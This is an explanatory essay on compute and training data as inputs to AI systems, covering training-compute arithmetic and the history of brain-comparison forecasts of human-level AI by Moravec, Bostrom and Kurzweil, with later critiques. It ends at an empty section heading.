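# Computing power and training data as the inputs to AI performance, and why early forecasts looked at computing power

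## What compute and data are, and how training combines them

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today get their abilities from training, in which a computer gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system that uses those numbers does well on examples. Training requires two inputs, compute (the arithmetic that the computers perform) and training data (the examples). Systems generally perform better when their developers use more of both, so forecasters track the growth of both inputs. From the 1970s to the 2000s, however, forecasters based their predictions of human-level AI (AI able to do most of the mental work that people do) almost entirely on the growth of computing power and hardly considered data.

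### Compute

Researchers use the word "compute" for both an amount of arithmetic and the speed at which a machine does it. They count the amount in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, in the format that computers use for numbers with a decimal point. They measure the speed in operations per second, written FLOP/s. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* likens the amount to the length of a route, which is fixed, while the travel time depends on the vehicle.

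The amount of computation is therefore the rate multiplied by the time. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so it can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, according to the online guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). Real training runs are slower because the chips often wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI training runs. Epoch AI estimates that large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the peak rate. Some papers count in petaflop/s-days instead of FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

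Developers use compute for training, which produces the finished system, and for inference, which means running that system each time someone asks it a question. A published figure for training compute usually covers only the final training run. Developers also make trial runs to choose the design and settings, and *Transformative AI and Compute* warns that the total cost of development can differ a good deal from the cost of the final run.

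### Data, parameters and loss

The clearest case is the language model, a system that predicts the next piece of a text and underlies today's chatbots. Its training data is mostly collected writing, which software first cuts into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a collection of web pages with 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

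A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model's size is how many it has. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. The model uses most of its parameters to multiply incoming numbers. It then adds up many of these products and passes the sum to the next layer of the network.

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text with a single number called the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and 0.69 if it was one half. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers average the loss over many positions, and a lower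 average means better prediction.

An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, which amounted to almost six epochs of their dataset. The number of epochs can also differ between sources within a single run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a run of 1.4 trillion tokens at the AI company DeepMind that went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only 13% of the available computer code.

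Training data can be generated during training as well as collected beforehand. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, describe the usual sequence for large language models. Developers first train on massive amounts of general text, then on much smaller curated sets. After that, they may ask people to rank the model's answers, train a second model to imitate the rankings, and use its scores to improve the first. That last stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and learns from it. The scores can also come from an interactive environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a programming task with automatic tests. The system's actions there and the resulting scores are also training data.

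### One training step and what it costs

Training repeats one short procedure many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text, half a million tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' usual setting, through the model to get predictions. It then compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and computes the loss. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch.

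Counting arithmetic operations gives the compute needed for a training step. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many, or 4N. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla explain in Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* that each layer now needs two calculations of the same size as the forward one. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculations. Updating the parameters adds little compute because it happens once per batch, not once per token. Even an elaborate update rule takes only about 18 operations per parameter, compared with about three million per parameter for the forward and backward passes over a batch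 of half a million tokens.

Forward and backward together therefore cost about 6N operations per token. If D is the number of tokens that the model processes in the whole run, the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked this approximation against a detailed count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. Regulators also use figures of this kind. PPC Land's trade press article *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is what 6ND gives.

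When the developer has not published N and D, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak rate and the share of that peak the chips achieve. In another of the Commission's examples, training takes 370,000 chip-hours on H100s and a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which works out to a sustained rate of 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, or half the H100's peak.

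The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this work adds about 5% for a model with 48 layers, a width of 1,600 (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the network) and passages of 1,024 tokens. For the same model with passages of 100,000 tokens, the omitted work would be several times larger than the rest. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for any one token, so N must count only those parameters.

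Authors also count N differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The choice matters mainly for small models. A model with two layers and a width of 128, one of the shapes Kaplan and colleagues trained, has about 0.4 million parameters without the embedding table and 6.8 million with it.

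### A worked example

By the formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues list almost the same run in their table, with 205 billion tokens and 1.23 × 10²² FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 40% of the H100's peak, would need 30 million seconds, or about 8,300 hours, which is most of a year. A thousand such chips could finish in a little over eight hours if each sustained the same rate while working together.

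Now double the number of tokens. The model is the same and so is the chip, but the run takes twice the operations and twice the time. More data costs compute, even if the data itself is free, because the model has to process it. The same doubled budget could also have gone into other things:

| Run | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Epochs | Training compute | Hours on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
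| Original | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 8,300 |
| More data | 10 billion | 400 billion | 1 | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 16,700 |
| Repeated data | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2 | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 16,700 |
| Larger model | 20 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 16,700 |

The compute needed to run the finished model on one token depends only on the model's size. Each token needs a forward pass but no backward pass, so the 10-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token and the 20-billion-parameter model takes double that. Training the original model takes as much compute as running it on 600 billion tokens, three times the number it was trained on. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to keep the model small and use the training compute on more tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that developers deliberately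 train small models on far more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the training compute, because a small model takes less compute to run.

### Linked inputs

Compute and data are linked but distinct. Extra compute can go into a larger model, more data or further passes over the existing data, and only more data requires new examples. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) replaces D in the formula with U × (1 + R), where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of times the run repeats them after the first pass. Compute rises with both U and R, but only U measures how much text the developer has. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses separate symbols for distinct data and tokens processed, which are equal only when training lasts a single epoch.

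The amount of compute used to train a system does not determine how much data it was trained on. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and later trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as Gopher but trained it on more than four times as much text.

At a given model size, training on more data takes more compute, so the two inputs tend to grow together from one system to the next. If the later system performs better, we cannot tell from the record alone whether the extra arithmetic or the extra examples made the difference. The formula 6ND doesn't help, because it gives the compute a run uses and has no term for performance. The three larger runs in the table use the same amount of compute, but the formula doesn't imply that they would reach the same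 loss.

In reinforcement learning, compute produces the training data as well as processing it. Each action a system takes in an environment needs at least one forward pass, and the environment may need computation to respond. This requires an environment and a way to score the results, which are easy to build for a board game but hard to build for something like running a hospital.

### Algorithms, and the questions that remain

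Accounts of AI progress usually name algorithms as a third factor beside compute and data. Algorithms are the methods that turn these two inputs into a working system, including the design of the network and the rule by which training updates the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two such rules, Adam and AdamW, on models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and AdamW gave better results at both sizes. For a model of a given size trained on a given number of tokens, the 6ND estimate of compute is the same under either rule. A better algorithm can thus improve a system without any change in its measured inputs, and it can also let developers match earlier performance with less compute or data.

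*Transformative AI and Compute* argues that compute is probably the easiest of the three factors to quantify, because it varies only in amount. Algorithms have no natural unit. Data can be counted in tokens, but that is a rougher measure. Schmidt and colleagues cite numerous studies that found substantial redundancy in training collections, so a model can gain much more from one collection than from another of the same length.

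How much does each input contribute to performance, and how far can more compute make up for a shortage of data? Why did forecasters start with compute and leave out data for about three decades?

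## Comparisons with the brain: how early forecasts were calculated

Early forecasters started with compute because the brain has a countable number of cells that signal at a measurable rate. If they treated that activity as arithmetic, they could express it in operations per second. They then extended the trend in computer speed or price to find the year in which a machine would match the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all used this method between the 1970s and the end of the 1990s.

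### Moravec's 1976 estimate

In the 1970s Moravec wrote computer vision programs for the PDP-10, a mainframe that executed about a million instructions a second. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), he blamed the slow progress of AI largely on how weak such machines were. He compared the problem to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and much easier with a strong one, and he set out to calculate how much computing power AI needed.

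Moravec began with vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points, refreshed ten times a second. In the retina, a thin layer of neurons performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, across the whole picture. He assumed the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as one such layer. At ten pictures a second, a thousand layers would perform 10,000 whole-picture operations a second.

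A PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, even with carefully hand-written code. A million-point picture is about 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds. To match the eye, the machine would have to be 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times faster. Moravec reduced this figure by roughly a factor of ten because a program can skip operations that a given part of the picture doesn't need, and he settled on 100,000 PDP-10s for human vision.

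Moravec's second calculation covered the whole nervous system. He measured computing power by how many different states a system can reach in a given time, expressed in bits per second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. For the PDP-10, he counted the instructions and memory locations it could choose from in each microsecond, subtracted the sequences that lead to the same result, and got at most about 10⁷ bits per second. The ratio is four million, which he rounded to "about a million".

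The two results are similar in size, but one covers only vision and the other covers the whole brain. Both rest on the assumption that neurons work efficiently. If many neurons duplicate one another's work, both results are too high.

Moravec estimated the date of human equivalence from the price of electronic components, which had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because cheap processors were about to enter cars and household appliances, and tenfold in the five after that. At 1976 prices, a million dollars would buy the parts for a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. After a thousandfold fall, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million of them, so a buyer with a million dollars could afford human equivalence in about 1986.

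### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

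McCarthy also argued from Moravec's own numbers. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could do everything that Moravec attributed to the visual system, for a single picture, in about 44 hours. McCarthy said that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model, the KL-10, would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly. McCarthy called the claim that AI researchers already had brute-force solutions to most of their problems "simply false".

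This is a strong objection, because a slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. Moravec's view that computer memory was also far too small partly answers it. The PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, so a million-point picture with eight bits per point would almost have filled it. He had also argued that fast machines let researchers try many schemes and learn from the results, which is hard to do when each picture takes two days.

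The objection is strongest for a program that people write by hand. Speed matters far more if the program has to learn to see from examples, because a single pass through a million pictures, at 160,000 seconds each, would take about 5,000 years.

### From the retina to the whole brain

By 1998 Moravec had stopped counting switching neurons and instead compared nerve tissue with working programs. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) uses the retina because biologists understand it well and because robot vision programs perform similar operations. The calculation has four steps.

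1. The retina reports about a million edge and motion detections for each picture, one for each fibre of the optic nerve.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, and therefore 100 million for a picture.
3. The retina handles about ten pictures a second, so it does the work of a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second.

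The first three steps compare like with like, but the fourth assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have given a factor of 1,000 and an answer of 10¹², a hundred times lower. The volume ratio is also rough. He described the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, and a full square centimetre would give a ratio of only 30,000.

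Moravec checked his estimate in two ways. The first used the chess computer Deep Blue, which had reached the level of the world champion with special-purpose hardware equivalent to 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought a great player could plausibly apply about that share of his brain to chess. The second used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, and computers had kept to about that ratio throughout their history. Both checks are loose, because the one-thirtieth share for chess is a guess made when he already knew the answer it had to fit, and one byte per synapse is a round number.

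Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second also assumes very efficient software. It allows 1,000 operations a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec acknowledged was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together without copying each cell.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain's level within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he estimated when enough computing power would cost about $1,000. With computer performance doubling every year, he put that date in the 2020s.

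### Counting synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power directly from its signals. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated this and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the ends of a range. The upper figure is for a computer that simulates every neuron separately, and the lower is for one that replaces groups of about a thousand neurons with something that takes less computation.

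For the dates he relied on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals. If the fastest machine in year Y performs M operations a second, the brain performs B, and the doubling time is T years, the machines catch up in

year = Y + T × log₂(B / M).

Bostrom started from a supercomputer that performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second in December 1997. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is 67 times higher, or about six doublings away. The formula gives early 2004 if each doubling takes 12 months and early 2007 if it takes 18. Bostrom wrote 2004 to 2008. For the upper figure, he gave 2015 and 2024 for the same two doubling times, which matches the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, a little over 17 doublings away. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

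The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so errors in the estimate have little effect on the date, as Kurzweil emphasized. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reports that Kurzweil in 1999 put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, Kurzweil gave the figure as 20 million billion calculations a second, from a hundred trillion connections simultaneously performing 200 calculations a second each.

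In a printed discussion, *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY SYMPOSIUM* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that a thousandfold error would delay his predicted date by nine years and a billionfold error by only 26. Those figures are right only if computing power keeps doubling about every 11 months for decades. If it doubled every 18 months, the delays would be 15 and 45 years.

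| Forecast | How the forecaster got the figure | Operations per second | Forecast date | When machines reached that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | A million PDP-10s, from vision and from neuron switching | about 10¹² | about 1986, for $1 million | A supercomputer by December 1997 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputers by about 2008; $1,000 machines in the 2020s | A supercomputer by October 2005 |
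| Bostrom, 1998, lower end | Moravec's retina figure | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | The same supercomputer |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper end | Neurons × synapses × signals × bits | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | Clusters of AI chips by 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections × calculations at each | about 10¹⁶ | Human-level AI in 2029 | Clusters of AI chips by 2021 |

### How the dates moved, and how they turned out

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls how his estimates changed. His first, written up in 1974, was about 10¹² operations a second. He thought a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could supply that power in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s nobody had started such a programme, and he moved the date to about 20 years ahead, if governments worked as hard on AI as on weapons research. In the mid-1980s he switched to the retina, scaled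 it up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴, which he expected in a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

The estimate thus rose a hundredfold while the date slipped from 1984 to 2030. The higher estimate explains only a small part of the delay, since a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings. The rest comes from the price, because Moravec had stopped expecting a national project and was waiting for a personal computer a few million times cheaper, which takes more than 20 further doublings. Comparing such forecasts requires knowing what kind of machine each forecaster had in mind.

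As forecasts of hardware alone, the early predictions did fairly well after a bad start. The date Moravec gave in 1976 was too early by more than a decade. Bostrom mentions a machine of 3 × 10¹² operations a second on order in about 1997 for $94 million, roughly thirty times the price per operation that Moravec had expected for 1986. Moravec had counted on a thousandfold improvement, but by the doubling times in his 1998 paper, computers improved only about 64-fold between 1976 and 1986.

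The late-1970s forecast of 10¹² in about 20 years was close to right, even without the special effort that Moravec had said it would require. Supercomputers then reached his later figures earlier than he had forecast. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10¹³ operations a second and cost about $6 million. Bostrom noted in a postscript of October 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, above Moravec's figure for the brain and well within the predicted period. Computers also reached Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ within its predicted period, since about a hundred of the H100 chips described earlier reach that speed at their peak rate.

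The forecasts for $1,000 computers are harder to judge. Kurzweil expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023. Reaching that rate would take 20 H100s, each of which costs far more than $1,000. Moravec's target of 10¹⁴ is much easier, and its date has not passed. These comparisons are all approximate, because an AI chip reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers, whereas Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer.

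Human-level AI did not arrive when hardware matched the lower estimates. In the same 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years, and in 2008 he again reported no major one. He had never claimed that hardware was enough. In his paper, he also guessed that neuroscientists would learn the brain's basic principles by about 2012. In 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at less than 50%.

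Limited access to computing power explains part of the delay. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, points out that AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because their budgets per machine shrank as fast as computers improved. A record supercomputer does not help AI research if it is running physics simulations. But limited access cannot explain why McCarthy's slow demonstration of vision never appeared.

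### The power to run a mind and the power to train one

Every estimate in the table is of the computation per second needed to run a mind that has already learned. The estimates leave out the computation used in learning, which takes a human brain decades. Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, estimates this separately. He assumes the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiplies by the roughly one billion seconds a person has lived by age 30, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP for training.

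The same multiplication with Moravec's 10¹⁴ gives 10²³ FLOP. A computer that matched his estimate would need 30 years to perform that much training. To finish in a month, it would have to be nearly 400 times faster, which would make the forecast date about nine years later if the doubling time were 12 months, or 13 years later if it were 18 months. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train and was not a human-level mind, so this much computation was not enough with the methods and data of 2020.

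Moravec distinguished between training a system and running it. In his 1998 paper, he expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything a robot could carry, to process large training sets and copy the results into many robots. His estimate did not include the computing power needed for this training. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years at the rates Bostrom used.

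Bostrom's formula has no term for training data. It contains a starting year, a doubling time, the speed of the brain and the speed of the machine, so it gives the same date however many examples a developer has. The logarithm in the formula reduces the effect of errors in the brain estimate, but it doesn't do the same for a shortage of data, because chips that double in speed every year do not double the number of examples.

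Moravec and Bostrom both estimated memory, which is different from training data. Moravec's 100 million megabytes are the capacity to store what a brain has learned, and that capacity still has to be filled. He noted that the human genome contains only a few billion bits. That is about a hundred-thousandth of his figure for the brain's memory, so by his numbers nearly all of the content has to come from experience. Bostrom named sensory input as a requirement but thought that cameras and microphones would easily supply it.

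### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of dialogues, including one with an imaginary Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky invented Moravec's lines, so they are not evidence of what Moravec would have answered.

Yudkowsky makes the arrival date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly what earlier writers called human-level AI) depend on three things:

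- how much computing power is available in each year;
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms in each year;
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can plot the first of Yudkowsky's three items on a graph, but nobody knows how to plot the second or the third, and not knowing either one is enough to make the forecast date unreliable. In his view, Moravec focused on the first because it was the easiest to plot. McCarthy had made a similar point in 1976, when he said that the ideas of the time might not be enough however fast computers became. Data is not among Yudkowsky's three items either.

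He also denies that the brain's computing power marks the level a machine needs. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in quick succession, and some calculations take far fewer operations when done in sequence. Neurons are also noisy and use about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy for their computation. Someone who understood intelligence well could therefore build it with fewer operations than a brain uses, though someone who understood it badly might need many more.

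Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer, because the two clearly use energy in different ways. He argues that people accept the comparison for computation only because they know so little about either brains or chips.

Computing power limits what a program can do, so the analogy is weaker than it looks. Moravec, for instance, compared the retina's nerve tissue with programs that perform nearly the same operations. But the analogy is a valid objection to the later step from the retina to the rest of the brain, for which no comparable programs existed.

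The imaginary Moravec reasonably answers the charge of false precision by arguing that an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by only about ten years, and that engineers should be able to match what blind evolution achieved with the same resources. Yudkowsky replies that by this reasoning the supercomputers of 1988 should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders. He also writes, incorrectly, that supercomputers first reached 10 trillion operations a second in 2008. The Virginia Tech machine did so in 2004.

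Yudkowsky considers repairing Moravec's method by counting the computation that created intelligence as well as the computation needed to run it. A character in his essay adds up the operations of all the brains in evolutionary history and gets about 10⁴³. Yudkowsky accepts that Moravec left out the computation needed to create a mind, but he thinks the new number is no more useful, because human engineers search for designs in a completely different way from natural selection. He extends the criticism to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, which used several brain and evolution comparisons to estimate training compute.

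Later events have partly supported both sides. Scott Alexander, who had described the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He finds that AI improved after 2020 much as Cotra had assumed, mainly through more compute and without the paradigm change he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. But he now thinks her central date, in the 2050s, is about 20 years too late. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which was much faster than she had assumed. Yudkowsky had said this progress was very hard to graph, and he had also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

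Erdil defends reasoning from the brain by comparing it with the usual alternative, extrapolating from what AI can already do. The economist Robin Hanson did this in 2012, when he asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do, and it had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil argues that this method will miss abilities that don't exist yet in AI, while the brain at least proves that they are possible and gives a rough idea of the resources they need.

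His comparison is more modest than Moravec's because he lists conditions that should be sufficient for human-level AI and does not claim that it will arrive when computers match the brain. The four conditions are 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run the system, 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime. In 2025, Erdil judged that developers could already meet the compute and data conditions for most tasks but still lacked the algorithm. He expects AI to reach human level first in tasks where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. He therefore expects this to happen in scientific reasoning before perception and movement, for which people have evolved very efficient algorithms.

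## Why the early forecasts left data out

Moravec and Bostrom never explained why their calculations had no term for training data, and it may not have occurred to them. We have to infer their reasons from what they and others wrote. A forecast that follows computer speed and never mentions datasets is weaker evidence of what its author believed than an explicit statement that data is easy to obtain, because an author can leave something out for many reasons.

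### A regular trend in hardware

Forecasters who used Moore's law could extend a record that went back decades. Bostrom noted that the trend had continued through the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he saw no reason for it to end with the silicon chips of the 1990s. However, the doubling time had gone from one year to two and back again, and he thought the trend had little predictive value beyond about 2012. Even so, forecasters could use it to estimate a range of dates. Neither his paper nor Moravec's contains a similar record of how much data learning systems had used.

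Slow hardware could also explain AI's earlier failures. Bostrom argued that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s and 1980s, because researchers had computers about as powerful as an insect's brain and got roughly insect-level intelligence from them. He did not count those failures as evidence against future success, because faster machines would remove this obstacle. A shortage of data would explain the failures equally well. Researchers in those decades also had very little text, sound or video in digital form, so we cannot tell from their results which shortage held them back.

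The documents clearly show that forecasters relied on the hardware trend, but they do not show that there was no trend in data. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalls reading about a data trend in a book that Kurzweil published in 1999.

### No agreed figure for experience

Forecasters took their target for computing power from the brain. Bostrom multiplied four numbers to estimate the brain's operations per second. He also checked whether memory might run short before speed did, and decided that speed was the critical quantity. He gave no number for experience, describing it only as "rich".

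Early forecasters would have found it hard to choose a figure for the data a person learns from, because the total depends heavily on what is counted. By Moravec's figures, the optic nerve has a million fibres, each sending a signal ten times a second. If each signal counts as one bit, one eye delivers about 10¹⁶ bits in the billion or so seconds before a person turns 30, ignoring sleep. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the same age, or roughly 300 million tokens.

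DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is more than 4,000 times the number of words the 30-year-old has had. At 16 bits per token, it is about 2 × 10¹³ bits, less than a four-hundredth of what passed through one eye. These two ratios differ by a factor of about two million, whereas Bostrom's and Moravec's figures for the brain's speed differ by a factor of a thousand.

This explains why nobody had a figure for experience, but not why nobody thought they needed one. Forecasters used very rough estimates of the brain's speed, and they could have used equally rough estimates of experience if they had thought it might run short.

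### Knowledge entered by hand

Much early AI did not learn from examples. Builders of expert systems, programs that imitate specialists such as doctors, interviewed people who knew the subject and wrote down their knowledge as rules. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to do the same for common sense. Bostrom described it as an encyclopedia-like store of knowledge with a program for drawing inferences, and said a team had "spoon-fed" it facts and rules of thumb for more than a decade. Such projects were limited by people's working time rather than by a shortage of examples, so a forecaster who expected AI to come this way had no reason to count training data.

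McCarthy's position in 1976 fits this explanation, since he thought that existing computers might reach human level if people programmed them well enough. The forecasts of the 1990s do not fit it, because Bostrom and Moravec both expected machines to learn and still left data out when they estimated dates. Bostrom rejected Cyc and wanted methods that needed less human input, and by 1998 Moravec expected large computers to process training sets for robots. Learning systems had also existed all along. The best known early one was the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s. Hand-entered knowledge can still explain why the field as a whole paid little attention to data before the 1990s.

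### Experience treated as free

Bostrom's paper is the most direct evidence for any of these reasons. It shows that at least one early forecaster considered data and dismissed it as a constraint within a paragraph. Bostrom wrote that a brain-like AI needs a suitable initial network and a "rich flux of sensory input", as well as fast hardware and good learning rules. He thought cameras and microphones would easily supply this input, and he also suggested touch sensors, along with robot limbs and a loudspeaker so that the system could interact with its surroundings. He considered the initial network a more serious problem.

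Bostrom's own account of the brain should have made him more cautious. To show that engineers would not have to copy a complicated inborn design, he cited experiments in which the functions of the cortex depended on the input it received. In one, researchers redirected the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. If so little of a mind is inborn, it has to get the rest from experience. Bostrom concluded that the design might be simple without also concluding that the data would matter more.

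A steady stream of input can contain very few useful examples. A camera facing a quiet street records thousands of nearly identical pictures an hour, and a system could learn almost nothing more from them after the first few. The camera will not record a surgical operation or a proof in algebra, however long it runs. The pictures are also unlabelled, and a system learning to recognise bicycles from labelled pictures needs someone to mark which ones contain a bicycle.

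Bostrom saw part of this difficulty but treated it as a problem with algorithms. Neural networks at the time usually learned by backpropagation, the backward pass described earlier. He noted that this method needs an error signal for every output, and he doubted that anyone could supply such detailed feedback outside well-defined, specialised tasks. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, a rule closer to biology that needs no correct answers, though he thought it would probably have to be combined with learning from rewards.

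Language models later removed much of this obstacle. The next token in a text serves as the correct answer, so a model can learn by backpropagation from unlabelled writing. To that extent, Bostrom was right that raw input could be enough. But people produced that writing and recorded what they thought was worth recording, so a page of a textbook contains far more worth learning than the same number of bits from a camera.

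Experience in the physical world also takes time to collect. According to *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II by first imitating 971,000 games played by humans, or about 18.5 years of continuous play if a game lasts ten minutes. It then went through 60,000 years of play against versions of itself. A computer can run many copies of a game at once, and faster than people play it, but a robot with a camera gets only one second of experience per second. Collecting 60,000 years of it within a year would take 60,000 robots.

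### Compute as the easiest input to measure

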